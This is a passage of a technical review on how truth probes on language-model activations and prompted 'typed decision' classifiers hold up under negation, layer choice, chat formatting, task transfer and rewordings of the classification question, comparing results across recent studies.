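The classifier is usually linear. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a logistic regression that computes the probability that a statement is true as p = σ(w · (h − μ)). Here h is the statement's activation vector, μ is the average activation vector over the training set, and σ turns a score into a probability. The learned vector w is the truth direction, because moving an activation along it raises the probability of "true". The simpler difference-of-means probe sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

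Bao and colleagues tested whether the probes were creating the separation between true and false statements. They trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B after replacing its weights with random numbers, and AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.58. With the pretrained weights, all four reached 1.0. The separation therefore comes from pretraining, but it may not be based on truth, because any property that accompanies truth in the training statements would produce the same score.

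Wording is one such property. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained only on the words of the statements were close to chance on most truth datasets. Wording therefore does not explain the probes' high in-distribution scores, but it can mislead a classifier when the form changes. A words-only classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another had an accuracy of 0.00 on "smaller than" statements, presumably because the same two numbers in the same order now have the opposite label. On the same transfer, published probes had an accuracy of 0.07 on Llama-2-13B, where they mislabeled almost every statement, and 0.55 on Llama-2-70B.

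### Two directions for truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that an earlier type of truth probe, a small neural network introduced by Azaria and Mitchell, failed on negated versions of the kind of statement it was trained on. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, put the loss of accuracy at roughly 20%. Marks and Tegmark, as quoted in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), thought that such probes might detect features that are only correlated with truth in the training data.

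Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed a more specific explanation, summarised by Poulis and colleagues, in which truth affects the activations along two directions. The general direction, t_G, separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they contain a negation. The polarity-dependent direction, t_P, separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements.

A little algebra shows what this account predicts. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

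τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

For affirmative statements, the average difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe trained on them uses the direction t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between the probe's average scores for true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is the longer vector, the probe works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it has no signal, and if t_P is longer, it ranks false statements above true ones. The same probe design can thus succeed, fail or invert, depending on the activations. (A logistic regression probe follows this rule only roughly, because it also takes account of the spread within each class.)

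Bao and colleagues studied how the outcome varies between language models. For each topic, they trained probes on the affirmative statements and tested them on the negated ones. They counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

| Language model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct versions | 4 of 6 |
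| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct version | 6 of 6 |

They concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, and that Levinstein and Herrmann's result was due more to the language model than to the probe's design. In support of this, the four kinds of probe differed little on the more capable models.

However, the middle rows are weak evidence. A probe with no signal has about an even chance of scoring above 0.5 on each topic, so it would do so on at least four of the six topics 34% of the time. The extremes are more informative, since such a probe would have only a 1.6% chance of passing all six topics and the same chance of failing all six. Failing all six is therefore more likely to mean inversion than an absence of signal. These figures are approximate because the six topics are not fully independent tests of a model.

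### Early and middle layers

For each model, Bao and colleagues used the layer where true and false statements were farthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They trained the probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

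The probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, but on negated statements the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes in the middle layers did well on both forms. A developer who checked only in-distribution accuracy would therefore have no reason to prefer layer 20 to layer 6, although the two probes can give opposite answers on a negated sentence.

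Consistent with this pattern, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7 and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers t_G was much more important than t_P. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-direction structure as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

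The choice of layer may also explain some of the differences between models in Bao and colleagues' results. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layers 12 and 13, close to the point where the algebra above predicts no transfer, so partial success, on four of six topics, is unsurprising. They used the same two layers for Llama-2-7B, and probes from its later layers might have worked on negated statements too, but Bao and colleagues did not test this. Llama-2-7B may also represent truth less clearly, since true and false statements separated well at a particular layer for only one topic.

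The general direction can work very well with a larger model and a later layer. *Social Priors* (2026) used Bürger and colleagues' method to find t_G at layer 49 of Qwen3-32B. Its AUROC was 1.0 among affirmative statements and 1.0 among negated ones. Across 15 language models, AUROC on 200 held-out statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. Many errors remained at strict thresholds, with a median true-positive rate of only 50% at a 1% false-positive rate and 76% at a 5% false-positive rate.

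Negation also remains a problem outside simple factual statements. Mishra and colleagues trained medical probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and found that the probes systematically rejected correct sentences containing an explicit negation. They suggest testing whether a separate polarity direction would fix this.

### Statements and question-answer pairs

Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on single statements work on answers to questions. They trained on all the single statements, both affirmative and negated, using Llama-3.1-8B. The test data came from four collections of questions:

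- **MMLU** has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They took 50 questions per subject and paired each with its correct answer and with one wrong answer.
- **TriviaQA** has trivia questions with short answers. They had the language model generate 20 answers to each question.
- **SciQ** has multiple-choice science questions, which they presented with a supporting text.
- **BoolQ** has yes/no questions about a passage. They produced the false pairs by flipping the answers.

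A question followed by an answer, such as "Does the clinic treat children? Yes.", makes the same claim as the corresponding statement, so it has a truth label. The probe takes its input at the end of the answer. The experiment therefore tests the probe on a new way of presenting a claim, and does not show what a truth probe does with an unanswered question.

SciQ and BoolQ also use a different standard of truth from the training data. In both, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the supplied text, whereas the training statements are true or false of the world. If a passage contained a mistake, an answer that repeated it would be labeled correct even though it was false.

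Bao and colleagues concluded that the probes generalise to all four collections. Worked examples in the prompt generally improved the results. On MMLU, a prompt in which three of five examples had wrong answers helped about as much as one with only correct answers, so the probes seem to classify the final answer, with the earlier ones serving as context. Probes trained on statements had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself, so the target drop is negative.

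Poulis and colleagues say the probes "generalise" to MMLU and TriviaQA, but describe this transfer as weaker than the transfer to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", where all the probes also scored above 0.5. In a practical test on TriviaQA, 55.29% of all the answers the language model generated were correct. A probe classified 80.26% of the answers as true, and 64.06% of those were correct.

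Based on these three figures, the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

A change in who wrote the statements can be enough to make a probe fail. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) trained probes on Azaria and Mitchell's True-False dataset of simple statements. The probes generalised poorly to true and false facts that language models had generated from TriviaQA and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The models were Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B, both weak by later standards. A model's own errors may also be harder to detect than those in a hand-made dataset, because the model assigned them enough probability to generate them.

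### Transfer between tasks

Azizian and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion than Bao and colleagues. Their probes predict whether an answer the language model has just generated is correct. They trained one probe on each of seven datasets, three of which contain general trivia-style questions, and tested every probe on all seven. The main results are for the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

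Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test recall of general facts. Performance fell sharply for most other combinations of training and test datasets, especially those involving biology questions or mathematical word problems. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh did not solve the problem, and neither did a more complex probe that combined 16 small networks.

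They also compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs of probes scored below 0.5, but the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions scored above 0.7. Pairs with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

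The title's claim that the directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, is stronger than these numbers support. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. This model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Pairs with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 are therefore far more similar than chance would produce, although evidently not similar enough for reliable transfer.

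Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on a task it had not been trained on. With the usual threshold, it accepted 34% on average and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. It recognised only 52% of correct answers. They then tried a correction designed for new tasks, which sets a stricter threshold based on the probe's errors on several other tasks. With this correction, the probe accepted 9% of wrong answers but recognised only 24% of correct ones.

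All seven datasets consist of questions with answers, so a new sentence form is not the main cause of these failures. Poulis and colleagues found a similar limit using only declarative statements. They trained probes on statements about one city and tested them on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. The probes transferred poorly, even though the topic was the same. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. A linear probe could therefore find the information, but in a different direction. Statements that require counting seem to need a different probe from statements that require only recall.

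### Chat formats and conversation

Truth probes also need to work when the text around a statement changes. Language models used as assistants receive text in a chat format, which marks where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. Researchers often train probes on plain text without these markers.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined whether a language model represents a false fact as true after further training on documents that assert it. They trained probes on 200 true and false multiple-choice items in chat format, using activations from layer 35 of a version of Llama 3.3 70B. They report that the probes generalised well to Marks and Tegmark's simple true and false statements, but this does not show that probes trained on statements work in a chat.

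*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested the harder direction, training a probe on plain statements and applying it to other statements in a chat format. For Llama, the probe's performance fell to chance at layers 24 to 30 and held up only at deeper layers, so the study used layer 56. Even there, the scores shifted overall between the two formats, although the truth direction stayed the same. A threshold chosen on plain statements would therefore be wrong in a chat, even if the probe still ranked true statements above false ones. Mishra and colleagues found thresholds just as unstable across writing styles, with the best threshold for one language model ranging from 0.04 to 1.00.

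Even a short instruction can change the direction a probe learns. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple factual statements, the directions learned with and without this frame were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. At some layers, a probe trained on plain statements lost much of its accuracy on framed ones. Replacing the final colon with a full stop gave consistent results, so the change of last token was not the cause. The frame also helped probes trained on one-step arithmetic, whose average AUROC on simple factual statements was 0.96 without it and 1.0 with it.

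A probe can also learn to rely on the wording of the surrounding prompt. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers trained truth probes on some of five prompt wordings and tested them on another. One early-layer probe scored below chance (AUROC 0.404), and the researchers suspect it had learned a verbal cue that one of the wordings lacked. They recommend against averaging the five tests, because only one measures transfer to a prompt without the cue.

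In a conversation, a probe's output can change for a reason unrelated to sentence form. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first-turn answers and applied it, unchanged, after the user had replied. It found evidence that a user's assertions can shift the model's representation of whether a short answer is true. If the user insists that a true answer is false and the probe's score falls, the probe may be tracking the model's representation correctly. A developer who wants to detect factual errors would still count the lower score as a mistake.

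### Probes retrained on altered text

In all the experiments so far, the probe was trained on one sentence form and tested on another. If it fails, the language model may still represent truth clearly in the new form, but along a different direction. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) removed this ambiguity by training and testing each probe on the same altered form. If a probe fails there, this kind of classifier cannot separate true from false at the last token, even with suitable training data.

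The paper alters statements in five ways: adding typos, adding stray punctuation, negating them, reordering their clauses, and translating them into French and Spanish. Reordering produces sentences such as "Children, the clinic treats." The paper describes all five changes as preserving meaning, but negation reverses whether a statement is true, so the negated statements were relabeled.

To put the changes on a common scale, Haller and colleagues measured how unusual each version was for the language model. They used perplexity, which for a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N is

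PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A high perplexity suggests that the model's training data contained little similar text. The researchers checked this assumption with OLMo, whose training data are public. Perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occurred in those data.

Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the original True-False statements, AUROC was at least 0.96 for a linear probe, a neural-network probe, and asking the model whether each statement was true. Performance fell as average perplexity rose. The fitted lines had slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural-network probe and −0.64 for asking the model. The neural-network probe's slope was −0.47 on TruthfulQA, −0.77 on a set of elementary science questions and −1.76 on MMLU.

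It is hard to tell from the slopes how much performance would drop in practice. The paper calls them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor cannot be below −1, so the −1.76 must come from a different scaling. Another comparison in the paper gives −0.53 for the neural-network probe on MMLU. The effect has the same direction in these analyses but varies in size.

Typos, punctuation changes and reordered clauses lowered the neural-network probe's AUROC on True-False statements roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. Negation changed neither AUROC nor perplexity. Translation lowered AUROC markedly without measurably raising perplexity, so perplexity does not capture every way a sentence can differ from the training data.

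The result on negation also fits the two-direction account. A probe trained on negated statements can learn the direction t_G − t_P, which separates true from false among them. Only a probe that learned t_G + t_P from affirmative statements has trouble with negated ones. Haller and colleagues also conclude from their data that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported comes from the trained probe, not from the language model's representation.

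Some of the other losses may occur because Haller and colleagues' probe takes its input only from the last token. Noise or reordering can change the end of a sentence, and the information about truth might be easier to recover at another token. Their results therefore do not rule out that the model still represents truth elsewhere in the sentence.

### Apparent and real disagreements

The studies seem to contradict one another, but few of them measured the same thing.

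| Study | Training text | Test text | Language model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | affirmative statements | negated statements | eight Llama models, one layer each | AUROC above 0.5 on 0 to 6 of 6 topics |
| Poulis and colleagues | affirmative statements | negated statements | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every layer | near 0 in layers 4–10, high in middle layers |
| Haller and colleagues | negated statements | negated statements | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, best layer | no loss for the neural-network probe |
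| Bao and colleagues | affirmative and negated statements | question-answer pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | above chance, with many wrong answers kept |
| Azizian and colleagues | model's answers on one task | model's answers on another task | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, last layer | large losses between most tasks |
| Mishra and colleagues | textbook-style medical answers | two other medical exam corpora | four models, 2–8 billion parameters | AUROC lower by 0.12 and 0.21 |

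The first three rows are compatible on negation. Layer and training data account for much of the difference, and the language model probably accounts for some of it. Repeating Bao and colleagues' comparison at every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-70B would help separate the effects of capability and layer, which is hard to do at present.

On questions and answers, the studies differ mostly in how they define success. Bao and colleagues compare a probe with chance, while Azizian and colleagues compare it with a probe trained on the target task. If the target-trained probe scored 0.85, a score of 0.65 would be a success by the first standard but a failure by the second. Mishra and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.60 on one of their new corpora, which they call a break in the truth direction. All of those scores are above chance, so they would count as successes by Bao and colleagues'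 standard.

Transfer also depends on how similar the test task is to the training task. TriviaQA questions, like the training statements, concern simple facts, so Bao and colleagues' success on them is consistent with the transfer Azizian and colleagues saw among fact-recall tasks. MMLU is a harder case because it includes subjects that require calculation. Bao and colleagues do not break down their MMLU results by subject, so it is unclear whether the probes also worked on those questions.

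Changes of format, by contrast, can do almost no harm. Mishra and colleagues took 100 questions from the corpus with the largest loss and rewrote them in the style of the training corpus, leaving the answers unchanged. AUROC was 0.561 before rewriting and 0.559 after. They suspect the loss came from how the exam's writers constructed the wrong answers.

Mishra and colleagues disagree more substantially with Haller and colleagues about unusual wording. Their clinical-note and colloquial versions had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions, yet AUROC fell by an average of only about 0.10 across their three rewritten styles, even though the probes were trained only on textbook style. They conclude that the fragility Haller and colleagues describe does not extend to broad changes of style. But their probes started at an average AUROC of 0.775, so a drop of 0.10 removes about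 a third of their advantage over chance. Haller and colleagues' probes started close to 1, so their AUROC could fall much further before reaching chance.

Results on how model size affects robustness are also mixed. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did best on negation in Bao and colleagues' tests, but the same model had the steepest decline in Haller and colleagues' comparison, with a slope of −1.53. The much smaller Gemma-3 4B had the flattest slope, −0.07. Both findings could be right, since a model can represent negation consistently and still be sensitive to typos and translation. Measuring the loss from each kind of change separately at each model size would settle the question.

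## Classifiers that are given their question in a prompt

Fine-tuned classifiers and truth probes learn their task from labelled examples. A prompted classifier gets its task from a question instead, so the form of the question can vary as well as the form of the text. A developer can phrase the same check as a plain question, a command, a negated question or a statement with "right?" at the end, and the classifier's answer may depend on the phrasing.

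### From question to label

A language model can simply generate an answer, which software then matches to a label. Alternatively, the software can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, give a common formula. If option i is nᵢ tokens long, its score is

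ℓᵢ = (1/nᵢ) log P(option i | text and question)

The option's probability is exp(ℓᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over all options. Dividing by nᵢ keeps long option names from scoring lower just because they are long. If "complaint" scores −0.5 and "request" scores −1.9, their probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20.

Typed decision models return such probabilities without generating text. The company TypeSafe released the first, Jev, on 15 September 2026 and has not published its architecture or training data. Open models with the same interface soon followed. One of them, Laya, inserts a marker for each option into the input and computes the option's score from the activations at its marker.

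Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release. They found no evidence that the typed interface itself makes a model more accurate than reading label probabilities from a comparable language model. If two typed models differ in their robustness to a change in sentence form, the cause may therefore be the underlying model or its training. All the studies of typed models described here are recent preprints, and the study by Azizi and colleagues covers only small open typed models.

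### What a change in the question does to the answer

Changes to the question, like changes to the text, can preserve, reverse or void the correct answer. In the table, p is the probability of "yes" that a classifier gives to the plain question, and the last column gives the probability for the changed question that would be consistent with p.

| Form of the question | Example | Consistent probability of "yes" |
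|---|---|---|
| Plain | Is this message a complaint? | p |
| Command | Decide whether this message is a complaint. | p |
| Tag | This message is a complaint, right? | p |
| Explicit negation | Is it false that this message is a complaint? | 1 − p |
| Negative question | Is this message not a complaint? | p or 1 − p, depending on what "yes" confirms |
| Alternative | Is this message a complaint or a request? | none, because "yes" does not name an option |

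The wording of the question cannot affect a fine-tuned classifier whose input contains only the text. In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT on computer-generated support tickets and emails, and it classified every test item correctly however they worded the question. The test items came from the same generator as the training data, so this score does not indicate how well the classifier would do on real messages.

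### Accuracy compared with fine-tuned classifiers

Šuppa and Kopčan's comparison on 46 test sets, mentioned earlier, is the broadest comparison of a typed model's accuracy with that of published methods. Jev matched a published method, meaning it scored no more than half a point lower, on 12 test sets. After allowing for sampling noise, it was better on 8 and worse on 30, and the results on the other 8 were inconclusive.

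Jev did best on simple tasks. It matched the published method on five of the six test sets with two labels, and on none of the five with more than 300 labels. Most of its matches were against methods that had not been trained on the task's human labels. Where the published method had been trained on them, Jev matched it on only 4 of 38 test sets.

Labelled examples closed much of the gap. On 13 configurations drawn from 11 of the test sets, Šuppa and Kopčan used 500 training labels and a validation set in three ways:

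- **Optimised questions:** a search procedure rewrote the questions put to Jev, and a small logistic regression combined the answers. Together with calibration, this closed a median 72% of the gap between Jev with a prompt alone and the published method.
- **Fine-tuned encoders:** models such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, trained on the same labels, closed 59%.
- **LoRA fine-tuning:** this method, which trains a small set of added weights, closed 97% when applied to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model.

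If the prompt alone scored 60 and the published method scored 80, closing 72%, 59% and 97% of the gap would give scores of 74.4, 71.8 and 79.4.

Jev scored lower on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of these shortfalls to annotation rules that are not evident from the label names. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev gave this label to 85 posts, and the annotators gave it to 150. Šuppa and Kopčan attributed four more shortfalls to large label sets and one to rounded probabilities. The other 11 had other or unclear causes.

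The study does not list sentence form among the causes, but it could not have measured its effect because it used one question per task and did not compare texts of different forms. The evidence that unstated rules are a cause is modest. Adding 65 sentences that state such rules raised scores by 2.5 points, while the full optimised questions raised them by 14.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from other changes to the questions or from the logistic regression.

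### "Is it false that"

Negating a yes/no question directly tests whether a classifier responds correctly to the question's form. In an invented example, a classifier is given the text "The clinic treats patients of every age" and the question "Does the clinic treat children?", and it returns a probability of 0.90 for "yes". It should return 0.10 when the question is changed to "Is it false that the clinic treats children?" If it returns 0.90 again, it has reversed its judgement, because that answer implies a probability of only 0.10 that the clinic treats children.

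The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1, but in this example they add up to 1.80. A developer can run this check on any text without knowing the correct answer.

Azizi and colleagues tested four open typed models, with 322 to 421 million parameters, on questions from seven yes/no tasks. The tasks included judging whether a film review is positive and whether a contract contains a particular kind of unfair term. For comparison, they also tested two small language models from the Qwen2.5 family. When a question was negated, they converted the answer back into a judgement about the original claim, so a classifier that handles negation perfectly would have the same accuracy on both forms and no reversals. The table gives percentages.

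| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, negated | Judgements reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 64.2 | 35.8 | 98.3 |
| Laya, English version | 65.8 | 34.5 | 98.2 |
| Laya, multilingual version | 64.4 | 37.2 | 96.6 |
| VON | 73.8 | 26.3 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55.9 | 41.1 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.2 | 27.8 | 79.7 |

The typed models' probability of "yes" barely changed when the question was negated. A model that gives the same yes-or-no answers to the negated question goes from an accuracy of a to 1 − a, and the typed models' accuracy changed by almost exactly this amount. Adding an instruction to attend to the question's polarity made no difference for Laya's typed-decisions version, which scored 35.5%, but raised the larger Qwen model's accuracy from 27.8% to 35.4%.

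Azizi and colleagues conclude that the typed models handle negation worse than the larger Qwen model. The comparison does not show that the typed interface causes the difference. The smaller Qwen model is closer to the typed models in size, and it reversed 93.3% of its judgements. The larger Qwen model's lower reversal rate did not make it more accurate on negated questions. The three percentages in its row imply that it reversed about 88% of the judgements it originally got right, but only about 62% of those it got wrong.

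Confidence scores do not reveal this failure. If a classifier returns the same probabilities for both questions, its confidence stays the same when the judgement is reversed. If that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 on the original question, the AUROC on the reversed question would be 0.20, because right answers become wrong and vice versa.

### Typed models that handle negation

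Not all typed models have this failure. Sharma and colleagues asked six of them whether the writers of 500 generated support tickets were angry. They then asked two versions of the question with the opposite answer: whether the customer was calm rather than angry or hostile, and whether the message had a tone "free of anger". Kev is a family of open typed models built on Qwen3.5 language models. The inconsistency columns show how far, on average, the probabilities of "yes" to the original question and to its opposite were from adding up to 1.

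| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, "calm" | Accuracy, "free of anger" | Inconsistency, "calm" | Inconsistency, "free of anger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Kev-9B | 99 | 100 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Kev-4B | 99 | 99 | 98 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Kev-0.8B | 99 | 91 | 52 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Laya, English version | 84 | 19 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 90 | 28 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

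Both Laya models failed again, so their weakness does not depend on the phrase "Is it false that". Jev and the two larger Kev models had almost no difficulty. The smallest Kev model managed the first version but scored 52% on the second, where always answering "calm" would have scored about 71%.

Size probably matters, at least within the Kev family. Laya is smaller still, but it also uses a different kind of model, an encoder related to BERT, so these results do not separate the effect of size from that of architecture. The tests also differ in difficulty. "Calm" and "free of anger" describe the opposite state directly, while "Is it false that" requires the classifier to reverse its answer to the whole claim that follows. Nobody has reported Jev's results on Azizi and colleagues' version.

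Jev's success with anger carried over only partly to detecting phishing emails. It was right 99% of the time both when asked whether a message was a phishing attack and when asked whether it was legitimate. When asked "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?", it was right only 76% of the time. Some of this drop may be because the question has a different meaning, since a cautious person could think an email is probably genuine without thinking it safe to treat it that way. The reworded question is therefore a weaker test of negation than the anger questions.

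### Asking for the worse text

A question can also reverse the correct choice without containing a negation. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) gave three typed models pairs of texts and asked which text was better, then which was worse. A model that chooses the first text as better should choose the second as worse. Agrawal and Mamidi compared the models' choices with human preferences for jokes, replies to requests, and summaries.

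| Pairs | Jev, "better" | Jev, change with "worse" | Clef Flash, "better" | Clef Flash, change with "worse" | Perplexity Decider, "better" | Perplexity Decider, change with "worse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 73.4 | −1.2 | 67.5 | −2.1 | 76.8 | +0.9 |
| Helpfulness | 68.6 | −1.2 | 61.9 | −15.8 | 73.5 | −1.1 |
| Summaries | 79.0 | −4.5 | 74.4 | −23.4 | 77.1 | +1.7 |

The figures are percentages of agreement with people, and the changes are in percentage points. Only Jev's loss on summaries and Clef Flash's losses on helpfulness and summaries were statistically significant. Clef Flash chose the same reply as both more helpful and less helpful in 67.7% of pairs. Ordinary variation cannot explain this, because repeating an identical request changed its choice only about 3% of the time.

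Clef Flash did respond partly to the change of question. Its agreement on helpfulness fell from 61.9% to 46.1%, but it would have fallen to 38.2% if the model had always chosen the same text for both questions. Its agreement on humour barely changed, so a developer could test the reversed question on one task, find no problem, and still get poor results on another.

### Rewordings that keep the correct answer

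Some typed models hardly change their answers when a rewording preserves the meaning. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, tested Jev, Clef, Kev-27B and GPT-6 Luna Decisions (a typed model from OpenAI), along with three ordinary language models. Much of the work involved classifying table rows, for example by whether a person will donate blood.

Turning the classification question into a yes/no question, such as "Is the target class yes?", lowered macro-F1 by at most 2 points for Jev, Clef and Kev-27B, but by 14 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Clef and Kev-27B were developed from Qwen3.8-27B, so their extra training or the way they return answers probably explains the difference. Llama-3.3-70B answered "Yes." so often that half of its outputs were unusable. However, only paraphrasing the instructions affected typed and ordinary models to a similar degree.

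Renaming or reordering the options changed 2% to 8% of the classifications made by the typed models Jev, Clef and Kev-27B, compared with 14% to 30% for the two open language models. A typed interface does not guarantee this stability, however. Reversing the order of the options changed 23% of the classifications made by GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which is also a typed model, although it gave the same answer every time the researchers repeated an identical request.

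The form of the input mattered more. Presenting the same row as sentences, a list or another table format changed 12% to 21% of each model's classifications. Average performance often changed much less, because many of these changes were in borderline cases, which were about as likely to become right as wrong. These results are for numbers and table entries, so the rates may be different for ordinary prose.

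Jev was more sensitive to wording when a question contained a complicated rule that required several steps. Sharma and colleagues asked it to give support tickets a priority from 0 to 4 based on urgency, anger and the customer's account type. Its accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% across different wordings of the same rule. Kev-9B's accuracy varied less, by 18 points, but was much lower, with a median of 56.5% compared with 87.4% for Jev.

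A classifier's confidence may help identify which answers would change when the wording changes but the correct answer does not. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the quarter of row classifications in which Jev was most confident, only 0.9% changed under any rewrite of the table. Low confidence marks borderline cases, which change most easily. Confidence does not help detect the error when a classifier confidently gives the same answer to a question and its negation.

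### Option names and definitions

Prompts often include a name and a definition for each option, and the two can influence the answer separately. In a prompt for sorting support tickets, for example, the option "escalate" might have the definition "the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for money back". The definition contains the rule, and the name is only supposed to identify the option.

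Azizi and colleagues found that Laya relied mainly on the class names. On three sentiment and NLI tasks, deleting every definition changed the accuracy of its typed-decisions version only slightly, from 84.9% to 85.6%. When they gave each class the name of another class but kept its correct definition, accuracy fell to 13.6%. On generated tickets where only the definitions stated the rule, replacing the names "escalate" and "hold" with "A" and "B" raised accuracy from 74.2% to 89.3%. With the same replacement, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, rose by 12 points.

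The problem came from how the software assembled the prompt. Laya's software puts each option's name before its definition, while VON's gives the model only the definition. Removing the names from Laya's input made its answers independent of them, without retraining. Adding the names to VON's input created the problem, and its accuracy with swapped names fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. This contradicts Sun and colleagues' earlier explanation, which attributed similar errors in Jev to the typed interface.

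VON nevertheless reversed 97.1% of its judgements when the question was negated. A model can be completely unaffected by the names of its options and still ignore "Is it false that", so a developer has to test for both. Zhang and colleagues' results for option names were more stable than those for Laya, but the two sets of results do not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues tested other models and used neutral names or synonyms, never names that contradicted the definitions.

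### What "yes" means after a negative question

When the question is negative, the classifier may start its answer with a different word even though its judgement is the same. An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "Yes" or "No". In Japanese, the word for "yes" normally confirms the negative statement in such a question. German and French each have a separate word for contradicting it, "doch" and "si" respectively.

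Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, tested how language models answer such questions. They collected about 1.1 million replies from eight models, in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The questions concerned up to 105 short stories about moral choices and took four forms:

- **Plain:** "Was what Finn did wrong?"
- **Negative:** "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"
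- **Alternative:** a question that offers both "wrong" and "right".
- **Or-not:** the plain question followed by "or not?"

In one part of the experiment, each reply had to begin with "yes" or "no" and continue with a sentence. Huang and colleagues interpreted the opening word by a fixed rule, under which "yes" after "Wasn't it wrong?" means it was wrong. They had another language model judge the meaning of the full sentence. When both methods gave a clear answer, their results differed 3.3% of the time after plain questions and 31.3% of the time after negative ones.

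The full sentences suggest that the models' underlying judgements changed little. When models answered freely in a sentence, their judgements of the stories after plain and negative questions had a median correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.73 for the opening words alone. Agreement was also high between the other question forms. The experimenter's rule for interpreting "yes" therefore caused much of the apparent change.

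The error estimates depend on how accurately the judge model read the sentences. In a targeted check, three other judge configurations upheld the sentence reading in 93% to 96% of the conflicting replies to negative questions. They upheld it in only about half of the conflicting replies to plain questions, so the 3.3% figure is probably too high and the larger figure is better supported.

A typed decision model returns a probability of "yes" with no explanation. If it gives 0.90 to "Is this message not a complaint?", a developer cannot tell whether "yes" means that the message is a complaint or that it isn't. This ambiguity does not explain the reversals that Azizi and colleagues found, because "yes" in answer to "Is it false that...?" has only one natural meaning.

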